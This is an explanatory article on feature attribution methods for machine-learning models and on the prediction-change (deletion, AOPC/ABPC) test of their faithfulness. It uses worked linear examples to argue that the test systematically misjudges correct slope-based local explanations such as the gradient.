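# Prediction Change as a Test of Feature Attributions, and Why It Misjudges Local Explanations

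## What does a feature attribution claim about a model?

A feature attribution explains one prediction by a machine-learning model by giving each input a number for how much it mattered to that prediction. The inputs, or features, might be the pixels of a photograph, the words of a film review or the entries on a loan application. With images, the numbers usually appear as a heatmap, often red where a pixel raised the score for the model's answer and blue where it lowered it. Developers use attributions to look for mistakes in what a model has learned, and a doctor could use one to see which part of a scan led to an image model's diagnosis.

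A classifier computes a score for every class and picks the class with the highest one. An attribution concerns one class at a time, and the model score s(x) is the number the model gives that class for the input x = (x₁, …, x_d). This score may be a probability or a logit, the raw number from which the model computes the probability in its last step. An attribution method takes the model and the input and returns a vector a = (a₁, …, a_d) with one entry per feature. In *The Directed Prediction Change*, Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025) define a positive aᵢ as evidence for the class, a negative aᵢ as evidence against it, and the size of aᵢ as the strength of that evidence. The meaning of "evidence" differs from method to method.

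### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it describes the model's behaviour accurately, whatever its numbers stand for. Some papers call this "fidelity". *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) contrasts faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation.

An explanation can easily be plausible without reflecting how the model works. A developer can train a second model on human-written explanations to produce fluent reasons for the first model's outputs, but nothing in that training ties the reasons to what the first model computes. In the worst case that Jacovi and Goldberg describe, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive but false explanation. The judge mistakes the explanation for the model's reasoning, and the mistake has legal consequences.

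An attribution can also look wrong and still describe the model correctly. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of the test posts correctly. For one of its predictions, their attribution method put weight on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. The training data supported this explanation, since "Posting" occurred in 22% of the examples and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Anyone grading explanations by how sensible they look would have marked this one down, even though it revealed a flaw in the classifier.

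Faithfulness also comes in degrees. One number per feature is far simpler than a neural network, so an attribution has to leave something out. Jacovi and Goldberg expect any method to go wrong on some input. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs, than look for a counterexample to disprove it.

### A slope or a contribution

An attribution can measure two quite different things. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) show this in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* with a model small enough to check by hand. It predicts an investor's total capital in ten years, C, from two investments:

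C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂

The investor puts 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 dollars into the second, which makes C = 115,000.

Suppose the investor wants to know where to put the next dollar. An extra dollar in the first investment adds 1.05 dollars to C, and an extra dollar in the second adds 10, so the second ranks first regardless of how much money is already in either. These two rates are the model's slopes. Together they make up a local attribution, which describes how the score responds to small changes in each feature around the input.

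Now suppose the investor wants to know where the 115,000 dollars came from. The first investment contributed 1.05 × 100,000 = 105,000 dollars and the second 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 dollars, so the first investment ranks first. (The paper misprints the second contribution as 1,000, which is inconsistent with its own total.) These numbers form a baseline-oriented attribution, which measures how much each feature contributed to the score compared with a baseline, in this case investing nothing. Both attributions describe the model perfectly, but they rank its two features in opposite orders.

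A slope and a contribution have different units, as Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) point out in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*. A slope is an amount of output per unit of input, while a contribution is an amount of output. For a model that scores loan applications by probability, the slope for age would be a change in probability per year, and the contribution of age would be an amount of probability.

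The ranking by slopes depends on the units of the features. If the investor counts the first investment in thousands of dollars, its slope becomes 1,050, which is larger than the second's, while the contributions stay the same. Contributions depend instead on the baseline. Suppose the investor would have made the first investment of 100,000 dollars anyway and wants to know what the second one added. The baseline is then (100,000, 0), and the contributions are 0 and 10,000, while the slopes stay the same.

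Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, argue by analogy with blame that attribution needs a baseline. When people blame an outcome on a cause, they compare the outcome with what would have happened without that cause. For object recognition, the paper uses a black image as the baseline, to represent the absence of everything. Other common baselines are an input of all zeros and the average of the dataset.

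In a linear model, a feature's contribution is its slope multiplied by its distance from the baseline. This calculation doesn't work for a neural network, because the slope changes between the baseline and the input. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example s(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, but relative to a baseline of zero the feature has contributed 1, the entire score.

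Sundararajan and colleagues count the gradient of zero as a flaw, since they require every attribution method to give a nonzero number to a feature that alone accounts for a difference in score. It is a flaw only if one wants to know the feature's contribution. If one wants to know whether a small change to x would alter the score, the gradient correctly indicates that it would not. Ancona and colleagues also favor contributions, which they say are usually what people want from an explanation, but they grant that slopes are the right tool for finding how to change an input to get a different output. Mamalakis and colleagues consider the two equally valuable.

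The word "local" has another, more common meaning. Many authors call an explanation local when it concerns a single prediction, and global when it covers the model's behaviour across all inputs. Mamalakis and colleagues use the word this way, and so does *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey that covers both slopes and contributions. In this sense every feature attribution is local. In the narrower sense, a local attribution is always a slope at or around the input. Ancona and colleagues added to the confusion by calling contributions "global attributions", so Iselborn and colleagues say "baseline-oriented" instead.

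### The main methods

The simplest local attribution is the gradient, aᵢ = ∂s/∂xᵢ, which is the slope of the score with respect to each feature at the input. In a neural network, one backward pass computes all the slopes. Some versions keep only the absolute values, so they don't show whether a feature counts for or against the class.

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many copies of the input, each with a little random noise added. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *SmoothGrad* after noticing that a pixel's slope can swing sharply between two images that look identical to a person, so the slope at one point may mean very little. The average is still an amount of output per unit of input, so SmoothGrad is a local attribution. It describes the model over a small neighbourhood of the input rather than at a single point, as the gradient does. Sarpong and Commey show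 that, if one keeps the signs, the average is exactly the gradient of a blurred copy of the model.

LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues used on the newsgroup posts, runs the model on many altered copies of the input and fits a linear model to the resulting scores, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attribution. Iselborn and colleagues class LIME as local, and its inventors designed it to match the model "in the vicinity" of the input. The label fits less well for text and images, where the linear model's inputs record only whether each word is present or absent, or whether each patch of pixels is intact or grey. A coefficient then estimates how much the score changes when the word is removed or the patch is greyed out, which is effectively a contribution relative to a baseline.

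Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the value of the feature, aᵢ = xᵢ·∂s/∂xᵢ. It is a baseline-oriented attribution with a baseline of zero, and it gives the 105,000 and 10,000 for the two investments. Outside linear models, it assumes that the slope at the input holds down to zero. This assumption fails for the flat function above, where the method returns 2 × 0 = 0 at x = 2 but the true contribution is 1. The method also gives zero to any feature whose value is zero. Smilkov and colleagues point out that if the software encodes black as 0, a black ball on a white background can never show up in the heatmap, even when the model recognised the ball.

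Integrated Gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, uses the average slope along the straight line from the baseline b to the input:

aᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂s/∂xᵢ (b + α(x − b)) dα

For the flat function, the slope is 1 from 0 to 1 and 0 from 1 to 2. The average slope is ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the correct contribution of 1. Integrated Gradients is baseline-oriented by construction, because its attributions always add up to s(x) − s(b), the difference in score between the input and the baseline.

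Shapley-based methods use a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Starting from the baseline, one switches the features to their actual values one at a time and records how much each switch changes the score. A feature's Shapley value is the average of its changes over every possible order, so it too is a contribution relative to a baseline. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced this approach as SHAP and proved that, among explanations that add up one number per feature, only one has a certain set of desirable properties. The number of orders grows so quickly with the number of features that practical versions approximate the Shapley values. DeepLiftSHAP, for example, uses a modified backward pass through the network.

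Even two baseline-oriented methods with the same baseline can disagree when features interact. For the function min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the straight line from baseline to input. The Shapley value gives each feature ½, because whichever feature moves from its baseline value to its input value last produces the entire change, and each feature is last in one of the two possible orders. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed Integrated Gradients, concede that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective".

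### Judging an attribution without the right answer

Anyone can check an attribution for the two investments against the formula, but for a neural network there is usually no known answer. Mamalakis and colleagues avoided this problem with an artificial task in which a network had to decide whether circular or square frames covered more of an image. The rule is simple enough to work out what each pixel contributes relative to a blank image. They trained the network on 450,000 examples, to an accuracy above 99%, so that it would follow the rule closely. The known answer consisted of contributions, so they warned that the gradient and SmoothGrad were not directly comparable with it. They had no true attribution for their other network, which counted bands of water vapour in simulated weather.

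Many researchers have therefore judged attributions by eye. Smilkov and colleagues compared heatmaps for 200 images and preferred those that highlighted the object rather than the background. They acknowledged that the scattered pixels in a gradient map, which look like noise, might be what the network really uses. Ancona and colleagues argue that visual inspection favours methods whose heatmaps match what people expect and penalises methods that may reflect the network more closely. Judging heatmaps against boxes that people draw around objects has the same fault. For example, Sundararajan and colleagues show a picture of a cabbage butterfly in which their method also highlighted the leaf, which may well have helped the network.

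Jacovi and Goldberg rule out human judgement as a test of faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to grade its explanations would not need them. They also reject measuring whether users do better work with explanations. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and would make better decisions, even though the highlights were unrelated to how the model made its predictions.

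Anyone who can run a model can check an attribution against it by altering an input and comparing the change in the model's score with the attribution. The result does not depend on what a person expected to see. Prediction change is one such check. It removes features in the order the attribution ranks them and records how the score changes.

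## How is prediction change computed?

To run the test, a researcher needs a trained model, an input x, an attribution for that input and a baseline. Most models can't accept an input with a gap in it, so removing a feature means overwriting it with the baseline's value. For a word in a sentence, this can be a mask token. The procedure has four steps:

1. Rank the features by their attributions, from highest to lowest.
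2. Run the model on the intact input and record the score s(x).
3. Overwrite the highest-ranked feature, run the model again and record the new score.
4. Leave that feature overwritten, overwrite the next one as well, and continue until all the features, or a fixed share of them, are gone.

If x⁽ᵗ⁾ is the input after t removals, the prediction change at step t is

PC_t = s(x⁽ᵗ⁾) − s(x⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾)

in the definition of Iselborn and colleagues. A negative value means that the score fell. The recorded score need not be the one that the attribution method used. Iselborn and colleagues compute their attributions from logits but record probabilities during the test, which they describe as common practice.

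The removals accumulate, so PC₃ is the effect of removing the third feature when the first two are gone. This matters when features interact. In the min(x₁, x₂) example, with input (1, 3) and a baseline of zero, removing either feature first lowers the score from 1 to 0, and removing the other then changes nothing.

The MoRF order, for "most relevant first", removes features from the highest attribution to the lowest. Researchers often repeat the procedure in the LeRF order, for "least relevant first", which runs from the lowest attribution to the highest. Plotting the score against the number of removals gives a perturbation curve for each order. If the attribution ranks the features well, the score should drop early in the MoRF order and stay high for longer in the LeRF order. The name "least relevant" is slightly misleading when attributions can be negative, because the first features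 removed are then those that count most strongly against the class, and removing them can raise the score.

Running the model once for each of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 × 224 photograph would be slow, so researchers remove square patches or a fixed percentage of the features at each step.

### A model with three features

A linear model with three features is small enough to test by hand:

s(x) = 2x₁ + x₂ + 4x₃

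Let the input be x = (3, 5, −1) and the baseline zero. The score is 6 + 5 − 4 = 7. Because the model is linear, the features' contributions relative to the baseline are these three terms, (6, 5, −4). The third feature has the steepest slope, but its value is negative, so it lowers the score here.

Ranked by contribution, the features leave in the order x₁, x₂, x₃ under MoRF and x₃, x₂, x₁ under LeRF. The scores are:

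| Features removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoRF score | 7 | 1 | −4 | 0 |
| LeRF score | 7 | 11 | 6 | 0 |
| LeRF minus MoRF | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The prediction changes in the MoRF order are −6, −5 and +4, which are the contributions with their signs reversed. This is always true in a linear model. Both curves start at 7, when the input is intact, and end at 0, when only the baseline is left. A different ranking could change only the points in between.

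### From the curves to one number

Comparing methods over thousands of inputs requires a single number per curve. The usual one is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, which Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, defined as the average drop in score over all points of the MoRF curve:

AOPC = 1/(K + 1) · Σₖ₌₀ᴷ [s(x) − s(x⁽ᵏ⁾)]

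Here K is the number of removals. In the example, the drops are 0, 6, 11 and 7, so the AOPC is 24/4 = 6. The result is then averaged over the inputs in a dataset, and a higher score is better.

Papers differ on whether to count the starting point, where the drop is always zero. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) leaves it out and divides by K, which would turn the 6 into an 8. With a hundred removals the two versions differ by only 1%, but with a handful of features readers should check which version each paper uses before comparing numbers. Other papers report the area under the curve instead. If this is computed as the curve's average height, it is (7 + 1 − 4 + 0)/4 = 1, which equals s(x) minus the AOPC, so lower is better.

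AOPC gives early removals more weight, even though every point of the curve counts equally. A change at the first removal shifts every later point of the curve, while a change at the last removal shifts only one. Collecting the terms gives

AOPC = −1/(K + 1) · Σₜ₌₁ᴷ (K + 1 − t) · PC_t

In the example, that is (3 × 6 + 2 × 5 − 1 × 4)/4 = 6. For a linear model, the sum is largest when larger contributions have larger weights, so no ranking scores higher than the ranking by contribution. The five other orders of these three features give 5.75, 3.75, 3.25, 1.25 and 1.

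The average over all six orders is 3.5, so a random attribution would score 3.5 on average. (In a linear model, this average is always half the total drop from x to the baseline if we remove every feature.) The score of 6 is good because it is well above 3.5. Ranking by the slopes (2, 1, 4), which removes x₃ first, gives only 1.25.

AOPC is hard to interpret without such a reference point. Edin and colleagues compare two linear models of four features, both of which output 1 for the input (1, 1, 1, 1). One has weights 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the other has 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. The true contributions are known in both cases, and a perfect attribution gets an AOPC of 0.75 on the first model and 0.90 on the second (in the version that leaves out the starting point). The scores differ only because the second model's weights are more concentrated. Edin and colleagues propose finding the lowest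 and highest AOPC that any order could achieve for the given model and input, and reporting where the attribution falls between the two. Trying every order means testing six orders for three features and about 479 million for twelve, so they use an approximate search for longer texts.

A remedy that needs less computation is to subtract the LeRF result from the MoRF result. This gives the area between the perturbation curves (ABPC), which is the average gap between the two curves. In the example, it is (0 + 10 + 10 + 0)/4 = 5, which is also the difference between the two AOPCs, 6 − 1. Random rankings have an average ABPC of zero, since the reverse of a random order is another random order. A ranking that is exactly backwards gets an ABPC of −5, whereas its AOPC of 1 would only look poor.

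*A comprehensive analysis of perturbation methods in explainable AI feature attribution validation* (Šimić, Veas and Sabol, 2025) gives a further reason to look at both curves. In one example, a time-series classifier's probability for the predicted class fell from 1 to 0 after one removal in the MoRF order, but it also collapsed after two removals in the LeRF order. The overwriting itself was therefore disrupting the prediction, whichever features it hit. An ABPC close to zero reveals this, while the MoRF curve alone would look like a superb result.

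The plain ABPC treats a gap near the end of the curves like a gap at the start. Šimić, Sabol and Veas (2022), in *Perturbation Effect*, introduced a version that emphasises early gaps, because those depend on the features that the attribution puts at the very top and very bottom. With Lᵢ and Mᵢ for the scores at the i-th of m points on the LeRF and MoRF curves, it is

Σᵢ₌₁ᵐ (Lᵢ − Mᵢ) · ((m − i + 1)/m)³

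In the example, the intact input is the first of the four points, and the weights are 1, 27/64, 8/64 and 1/64. The weighted sum of the two gaps of 10 is 10 × 27/64 + 10 × 8/64 ≈ 5.5, and the first gap contributes more than three times as much as the second. The 5.5 is not on the same scale as the plain ABPC of 5, because the 5.5 is a sum and the 5 is an average. Šimić and colleagues now divide the sum by the largest value it could take, which puts it between −1 and 1 when the score is a probability. Iselborn and colleagues use the early-weighted ABPC to summarise prediction change in their experiments.

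An average over a dataset can hide that a method works well on some inputs and not at all on others. Šimić and colleagues therefore also compute the share of inputs with a positive weighted ABPC minus the share with a negative one. They combine this difference with the average weighted ABPC into one index, using the harmonic mean, so that a low value of either lowers the index. Because the formula uses absolute values, an attribution that consistently ranks features backwards gets the same score as one that ranks them correctly. Šimić and colleagues consider a consistent reversal useful because the ranking can be flipped, but a reader who sees only the index won't know to flip it.

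All of these numbers depend only on how the attribution ranks the features. The attributions (6, 5, −4) and (3, 2, 1) produce identical curves, although x₃ counts against the class in the first and supports it in the second. *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment* (2024) identifies this neglect of magnitude as a source of inconsistent quality scores and proposes a metric that also uses the magnitudes.

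### The same procedure under other names

In work on images, the test is usually called deletion. Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the deletion and insertion metrics in *RISE* (2018), which also proposed an attribution method. Deletion uses the MoRF procedure and summarizes the result as the area under the curve, so a smaller area is better. In one of their examples, described in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022), covering only about 4% of the pixels was enough to change the classification. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) adapted the metric to models that locate objects. It scores each partly covered image by the similarity between the model's output and the detection being explained.

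Insertion starts from the baseline and adds the real features back, highest-ranked first, and a fast rise in the score is good. In the three-feature example the scores are 0, 6, 11 and 7, which is the LeRF row of the table read from right to left, because adding the most relevant features first produces the same partial inputs as removing the least relevant ones first. The VXAI catalogue of explanation metrics, from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), therefore treats insertion and LeRF as equivalent. They are equivalent only if both use the same baseline, and Petsiuk and colleagues deleted towards a constant colour but inserted into a blurred copy of the image.

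*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) argues for deletion over insertion because deletion tests the model near the input, while insertion starts from an arbitrary, distant image such as solid black. This is true of deletion's early steps, which remove the top-ranked features, but a full deletion run still ends at the baseline. The choice between the two tests also affects which explanations rank best. In experiments that varied how finely the paper's own method divided the image, sharper maps did better on deletion and coarser ones on insertion.

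Text researchers tend to use comprehensiveness and sufficiency, two metrics from *ERASER* (DeYoung and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven datasets with human-marked evidence. In their simplest form, these metrics compare scores on two inputs instead of using a curve. Comprehensiveness is the change in score after removing a fixed share of the top-ranked features, and should be large. Sufficiency is the change after removing everything except those features, and should be small. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), Subhash, Chen and colleagues describe comprehensiveness as a check for false positives, meaning unimportant features that the explanation lists as important, and sufficiency as a check for important features that it misses. Edin and colleagues instead average over every number of removed features, which makes comprehensiveness the AOPC in the MoRF order and sufficiency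 the AOPC in the LeRF order.

Small differences in these definitions can reverse the result. In the example, keeping the top two features and removing x₃ raises the score from 7 to 11. Subhash and colleagues define sufficiency as an absolute difference, which is 4 here and counts as a mediocre result. Edin and colleagues keep the sign, so the difference is −4, which is an excellent result because lower is better. Neither definition is wrong, since the absolute version measures whether the top features reproduce the original score, while the signed version measures whether they are enough to keep it from falling.

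The prediction gap on important features, or PGI, also changes the top-ranked features together, but it adds small random noise to them instead of overwriting them. The altered inputs therefore stay close to x, and the method needs no baseline. PGI is the average absolute change in score over many of these noisy copies.

### From handwritten digits to scanned documents

The procedure comes from *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach et al., 2015), which also introduced the attribution method layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP passes the score backwards through the network, layer by layer, and divides it among the pixels so that the total stays the same. To test the attributions, Bach and colleagues used a network that classified handwritten digits and flipped pixels from black to white or from white to black, in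 the order of their attributions. They averaged the score for the correct digit over 1,011 threes and 983 fours. The average fell sharply when they flipped the highest-ranked pixels first and slowly when they started with pixels whose attributions were close to zero.

Some of the highest-ranked pixels were blank. In a 3, for example, the empty space on the left is evidence that the digit isn't an 8, and flipping the top-ranked pixels did turn threes into eights. If Bach and colleagues had graded the heatmaps by how well they matched the digit's outline, they would have counted the blank pixels as mistakes.

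Flipping works for digits because nearly every pixel is either black or white. Samek and colleagues extended the test to colour photographs by replacing patches of 9 × 9 pixels with random colours. They replaced 100 patches per image, about 16% of its area, on 5,040 images from each of three datasets, and repeated the test ten times to average out the randomness. LRP had the highest AOPC on all three datasets.

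The test then spread quickly. When DeYoung and colleagues brought it to text in 2019, they called the measurement of faithfulness "a topic ripe for additional research", but other researchers were already using versions of the test widely. The DFKI catalogue lists 75 papers from 2015 to 2024 under this heading. In these papers, researchers remove features one at a time or in batches, record the drop in score, the loss or the accuracy, and summarise the curves in most of the ways described above.

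Medical researchers also use this test. *Signal or noise?* applied 12 attribution methods to 90 networks that classify electrocardiograms. It measured how well the networks still classified after researchers had perturbed the top-ranked 30% of the input, rather than how the score for one prediction changed. It used the AUROC, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0.5 for guessing. The AUROC fell to about 0.50 with SmoothGrad's ranking and to 0.65 with those of DeepLiftSHAP, gradient times input and the plain gradient. With GradCAM, which produces coarse heatmaps from a late layer of the network, it was still 0.92. SmoothGrad is a local attribution, so local methods don't always do badly on perturbation tests.

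*DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky et al., 2026) applied the procedure to four models that read scanned documents. Two use only the text, one also uses the page layout, and one uses the text, the layout and an image of the page. For each model, the study ranked all the features together and removed 1% of them at a time. It compared 13 attribution methods on 17 metrics, including AOPC (minus the AOPC of a random order), ABPC and sufficiency. These three metrics ranked the methods similarly, but that is weak corroboration, because all three come from removing features in the same ranking or its reverse. Occlusion, which computes attributions by blanking out parts of the input and recording how the score changes, scored best on faithfulness overall. This is not surprising, since the test also blanks out parts of the input, and especially since the study used the same baselines for both.

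### Why the test appeals

Much of the appeal of prediction change is that it has few requirements. A researcher only has to run the model and read its score, without access to the weights or gradients or knowledge of the true explanation. The test works with any method that ranks features. The version that tracks the model's score doesn't require correct labels either. Samek and colleagues, for example, explained whichever class the model predicted, right or wrong. With a fixed baseline, the test also has no randomness, so two people who run it on the same attribution get the same number.

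Computing prediction change takes one run of the model for every removal, in each order. Samek and colleagues needed about 36 hours on a 20-core workstation to test two configurations on 5,040 images each, though hardware has improved much since 2015. The fixed order also limits how far runs can be shared between predictions. A model that labels every word on a form makes a separate prediction for each word, and each prediction has its own attribution and ranking. Saifullah and colleagues point out that a metric based on random removals can use one run of the model for all the words, while AOPC needs separate runs for each word.

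The test depends on what it means for a feature to matter, and Samek and colleagues call a region highly relevant if replacing its contents in arbitrary ways lowers the score. This definition describes a contribution much better than a slope. They tested LRP and heatmaps made from the size of the gradient, and on one of the three datasets the gradient heatmaps did worse than removing patches at random. They put this down partly to images unlike those in the classifier's training data, but they also said that the gradient addresses "a slightly different problem", that of finding which changes would make the image more or less like the class according to the model.

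## Why does prediction change misjudge a correct local explanation?

Linear models are the best case to examine because their correct local attribution is undisputed. In the model s(x) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d·x_d + c, the slope with respect to feature i is wᵢ at every input and for changes of any size. The gradient (w₁, …, w_d) therefore describes the model without error, so any poor score it gets is due to a flaw in the test.

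Removing feature i replaces xᵢ with its baseline value bᵢ and leaves the other features alone. The prediction change is

PC = wᵢbᵢ − wᵢxᵢ = −wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ)

regardless of which features are already gone. To get the largest drops first, one has to rank the features by wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ), which is their contribution. A ranking by the gradient uses wᵢ alone and leaves out xᵢ − bᵢ, the feature's distance from its baseline. That distance can change the ranking through its sign or through its size.

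### Wrong sign, wrong size

If a feature lies below its baseline, its distance is negative, so its contribution and its slope have opposite signs. This is the case for x₃ in the model s(x) = 2x₁ + x₂ + 4x₃ with input (3, 5, −1) and a baseline of zero. The gradient is (2, 1, 4), and it correctly puts x₃ first, since a small increase in x₃ raises the score more than the same increase in x₁ or x₂. But overwriting −1 with 0 is itself an increase, so the first removal in the MoRF order pushes the score up from 7 to 11:

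| Features removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoRF score, ranked by gradient | 7 | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| LeRF score, ranked by gradient | 7 | 2 | −4 | 0 |
| LeRF minus MoRF | 0 | −9 | −9 | 0 |

This is why the gradient's AOPC is only 1.25, against 3.5 for a random order. Its ABPC is −18/4 = −4.5, close to the worst possible value of −5. Someone who saw only these two scores would conclude that the gradient ranked the features in almost exactly the reverse of the correct order.

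Features below their baseline are common. Researchers often standardise their data, shifting and rescaling each feature to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and use the mean as the baseline. If the features are spread evenly around their means, about half of a typical input's features are below the baseline.

The ranking can also be wrong when every sign is right. Suppose x₃ were 1 instead of −1. All three features would then lie above the baseline, with contributions of 6, 5 and 4 and a total score of 15. Ranking by gradient still puts x₃ first because it has the steepest slope, but x₃ now contributes least because it is closest to its baseline. The scores along the MoRF curve are 15, 11, 5 and 0, which gives an AOPC of 7.25. The best order gives 8, and a random order gives 7.5 on average.

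The two investments in the example of Ancona and colleagues show the same failure on a larger scale. The slopes are 1.05 and 10, so ranking by gradient puts the second investment first. Removing it lowers the predicted capital from 115,000 dollars to 105,000, whereas removing the first investment would lower it to 10,000. The gradient's order therefore scores worse, with an AOPC of about 41,700 against 73,300 for the only other order. But an investor deciding where to put the next dollar would be right to follow the gradient.

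The rankings by slope and by contribution agree whenever all features lie the same distance above the baseline. In the four-feature examples of Edin and colleagues, the input is (1, 1, 1, 1) and the baseline is zero, so each feature's slope equals its contribution and the gradient gets a perfect score. The same would happen with a linear text classifier that records each word in a review as 1 and a removed word as 0. The gradient's score on prediction change therefore depends on how the developer encoded the features as well as on whether the slopes are right.

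In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) remove the distances from the test by adding a random amount between 0 and 1 to a feature instead of overwriting it. Every feature then moves by ½ on average, so in a linear model only the slopes affect the ranking. They conclude that the gradient and SmoothGrad get the best possible deletion score under this rule, but their proof drops a minus sign. Adding a positive amount to a feature with a positive slope raises the score, so the gradient's order is the worst one and its reverse is the best. The conclusion would be correct if the random amount were subtracted instead. The same attribution for the same model can therefore come first or last, depending on whether the test increases or decreases the features.

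### Why the gradient looks random on average

Papers normally report an average over many inputs. For a linear model, we can calculate the gradient's average without running anything.

The gradient of a linear model is the same at every input, so it removes the features in the same order every time. After t removals, the average score over the data is

E[s(x⁽ᵗ⁾)] = c + Σ_removed wᵢbᵢ + Σ_kept wᵢE[xᵢ]

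With standardised data, E[xᵢ] is zero for every feature, and if the baseline is the mean, bᵢ is zero too. Both sums are then zero, so the average score is c at every step. The average MoRF and LeRF curves are therefore flat, and the average AOPC and ABPC are zero. This holds even when the features are correlated, because the calculation uses only their means.

Random attributions also produce two flat curves on average, again because the order in which they remove features is unrelated to the features' values. Iselborn and colleagues include a random reference explanation, a single vector drawn once and reused for every input. In this calculation, that vector is no different from the gradient. Taking the absolute values of the slopes doesn't help, since the order would still be the same for every input.

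Ranking features by contribution gives a different result from ranking them by gradient because the order of the contributions changes with the input. If 20 features have independent, normally distributed contributions with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, removing the largest contribution first lowers the score by 1.87 on average. After ten removals the average drop is about 7.7. The remaining removals mostly take away features that counted against the class, so the average curve climbs back to where it started. The LeRF curve is its mirror image, which leaves a wide area between the two. With the gradient's ranking, the average drop is zero after any number of removals.

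The gradient can score very well on inputs where the features with the steepest positive slopes lie far above their means, and very badly where those features lie far below. These results cancel out, which leaves a middling average.

The calculation uses the linear score of one fixed class, averaged over all inputs, but experiments usually differ from this setup. Iselborn and colleagues, for example, record probabilities. A probability is a curved function of the logit, so its average can change while the average logit stays the same. Removing features brings the logits of different inputs closer together until they all equal c. If c corresponds to a probability of 20%, the average probability starts somewhat above 20% and falls to it. This happens in both removal orders, but if the steepest positive and negative slopes differ in steepness, it happens at different speeds and produces a small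 gap between the curves.

The choice of class also affects the test result. If researchers explain whichever class the model predicted, as Samek and colleagues did, the inputs for that class are not an average sample, because their features tend to have values that support the prediction. Removing features in any order then lowers the model's score on average. With two classes, switching the explained class reverses the sign of every slope and so swaps the MoRF and LeRF orders. The gradient tends to lose on one class what it gains on the other, though the two cancel fully only if the classes are balanced. In an experiment, the gradient should therefore perform close to a random order, but not exactly the same.

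### Which attributions get the best score

On a linear model, no ranking gets a higher AOPC than the ranking by contribution. A more general proof uses a property that Ancona and colleagues call Sensitivity-n. An attribution has this property if, for every set of n features, its values add up to the drop in score when all n are removed together. The contributions (6, 5, −4) in the three-feature example have it for every n. Removing x₁ and x₃ lowers the score from 7 to 5, a drop of 2, which equals 6 − 4. The gradient lacks the property because its values for those two features add up to 6.

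By construction, single-feature occlusion satisfies Sensitivity-1, and Integrated Gradients satisfies Sensitivity-n when n equals the number of features.

Iselborn and colleagues prove that an attribution that satisfies Sensitivity-n for all n is optimal under prediction change. More precisely, their Theorem 1 requires the property to hold at x and at every partly overwritten input between x and the baseline, and it requires the ranking to stay the same along the way. The proof proceeds one removal at a time:

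1. By Sensitivity-1, each attribution equals the drop in score from removing that feature alone. The feature with the highest attribution therefore causes the largest drop that any first removal could cause.
2. After the first removal, the input is a partly overwritten one, where the property also holds. The largest available drop again comes from the feature that ranks highest there.
3. Because the ranking hasn't changed, this is the next feature in the original order. The same argument applies to every later step.

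The condition about the ranking is redundant. If the attributions in every set of features add up to the drop in score from removing that set, then removing feature j lowers the score by aⱼ whichever other features have already been removed, so the ranking of the remaining features can't change.

The theorem shows that contributions get the best score, but it doesn't rule out that other attributions do equally well. Picard and colleagues settle this for linear models with a zero baseline. They use the rearrangement inequality, which identifies the pairings of two lists of numbers that give the smallest and largest sums of products, to show that a ranking minimises the area under the deletion curve if and only if it puts the features in order of wᵢxᵢ. They list gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE among the methods that produce this order. The gradient produces it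 only when multiplying the weights by the distances leaves their order unchanged, as it did for the input (1, 1, 1, 1).

Ancona and colleagues' Proposition 4 determines how far this extends beyond linear models. It covers five methods: gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion, a version of LRP, and DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a baseline backwards through the network. All five satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n if and only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task, in which case they also give identical attributions.

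The obstacle is that one number per feature can't record an interaction. In the min(x₁, x₂) example with input (1, 3) and a baseline of zero, removing either feature lowers the score by 1, so Sensitivity-1 requires the attributions to be 1 and 1. Removing both also lowers the score by 1, so Sensitivity-2 requires them to add up to 1. No pair of numbers can do both. (For some of the five methods, the absence of interactions is enough. The function x₁² + x₂² isn't linear, but occlusion satisfies Sensitivity-n on it for every n.)

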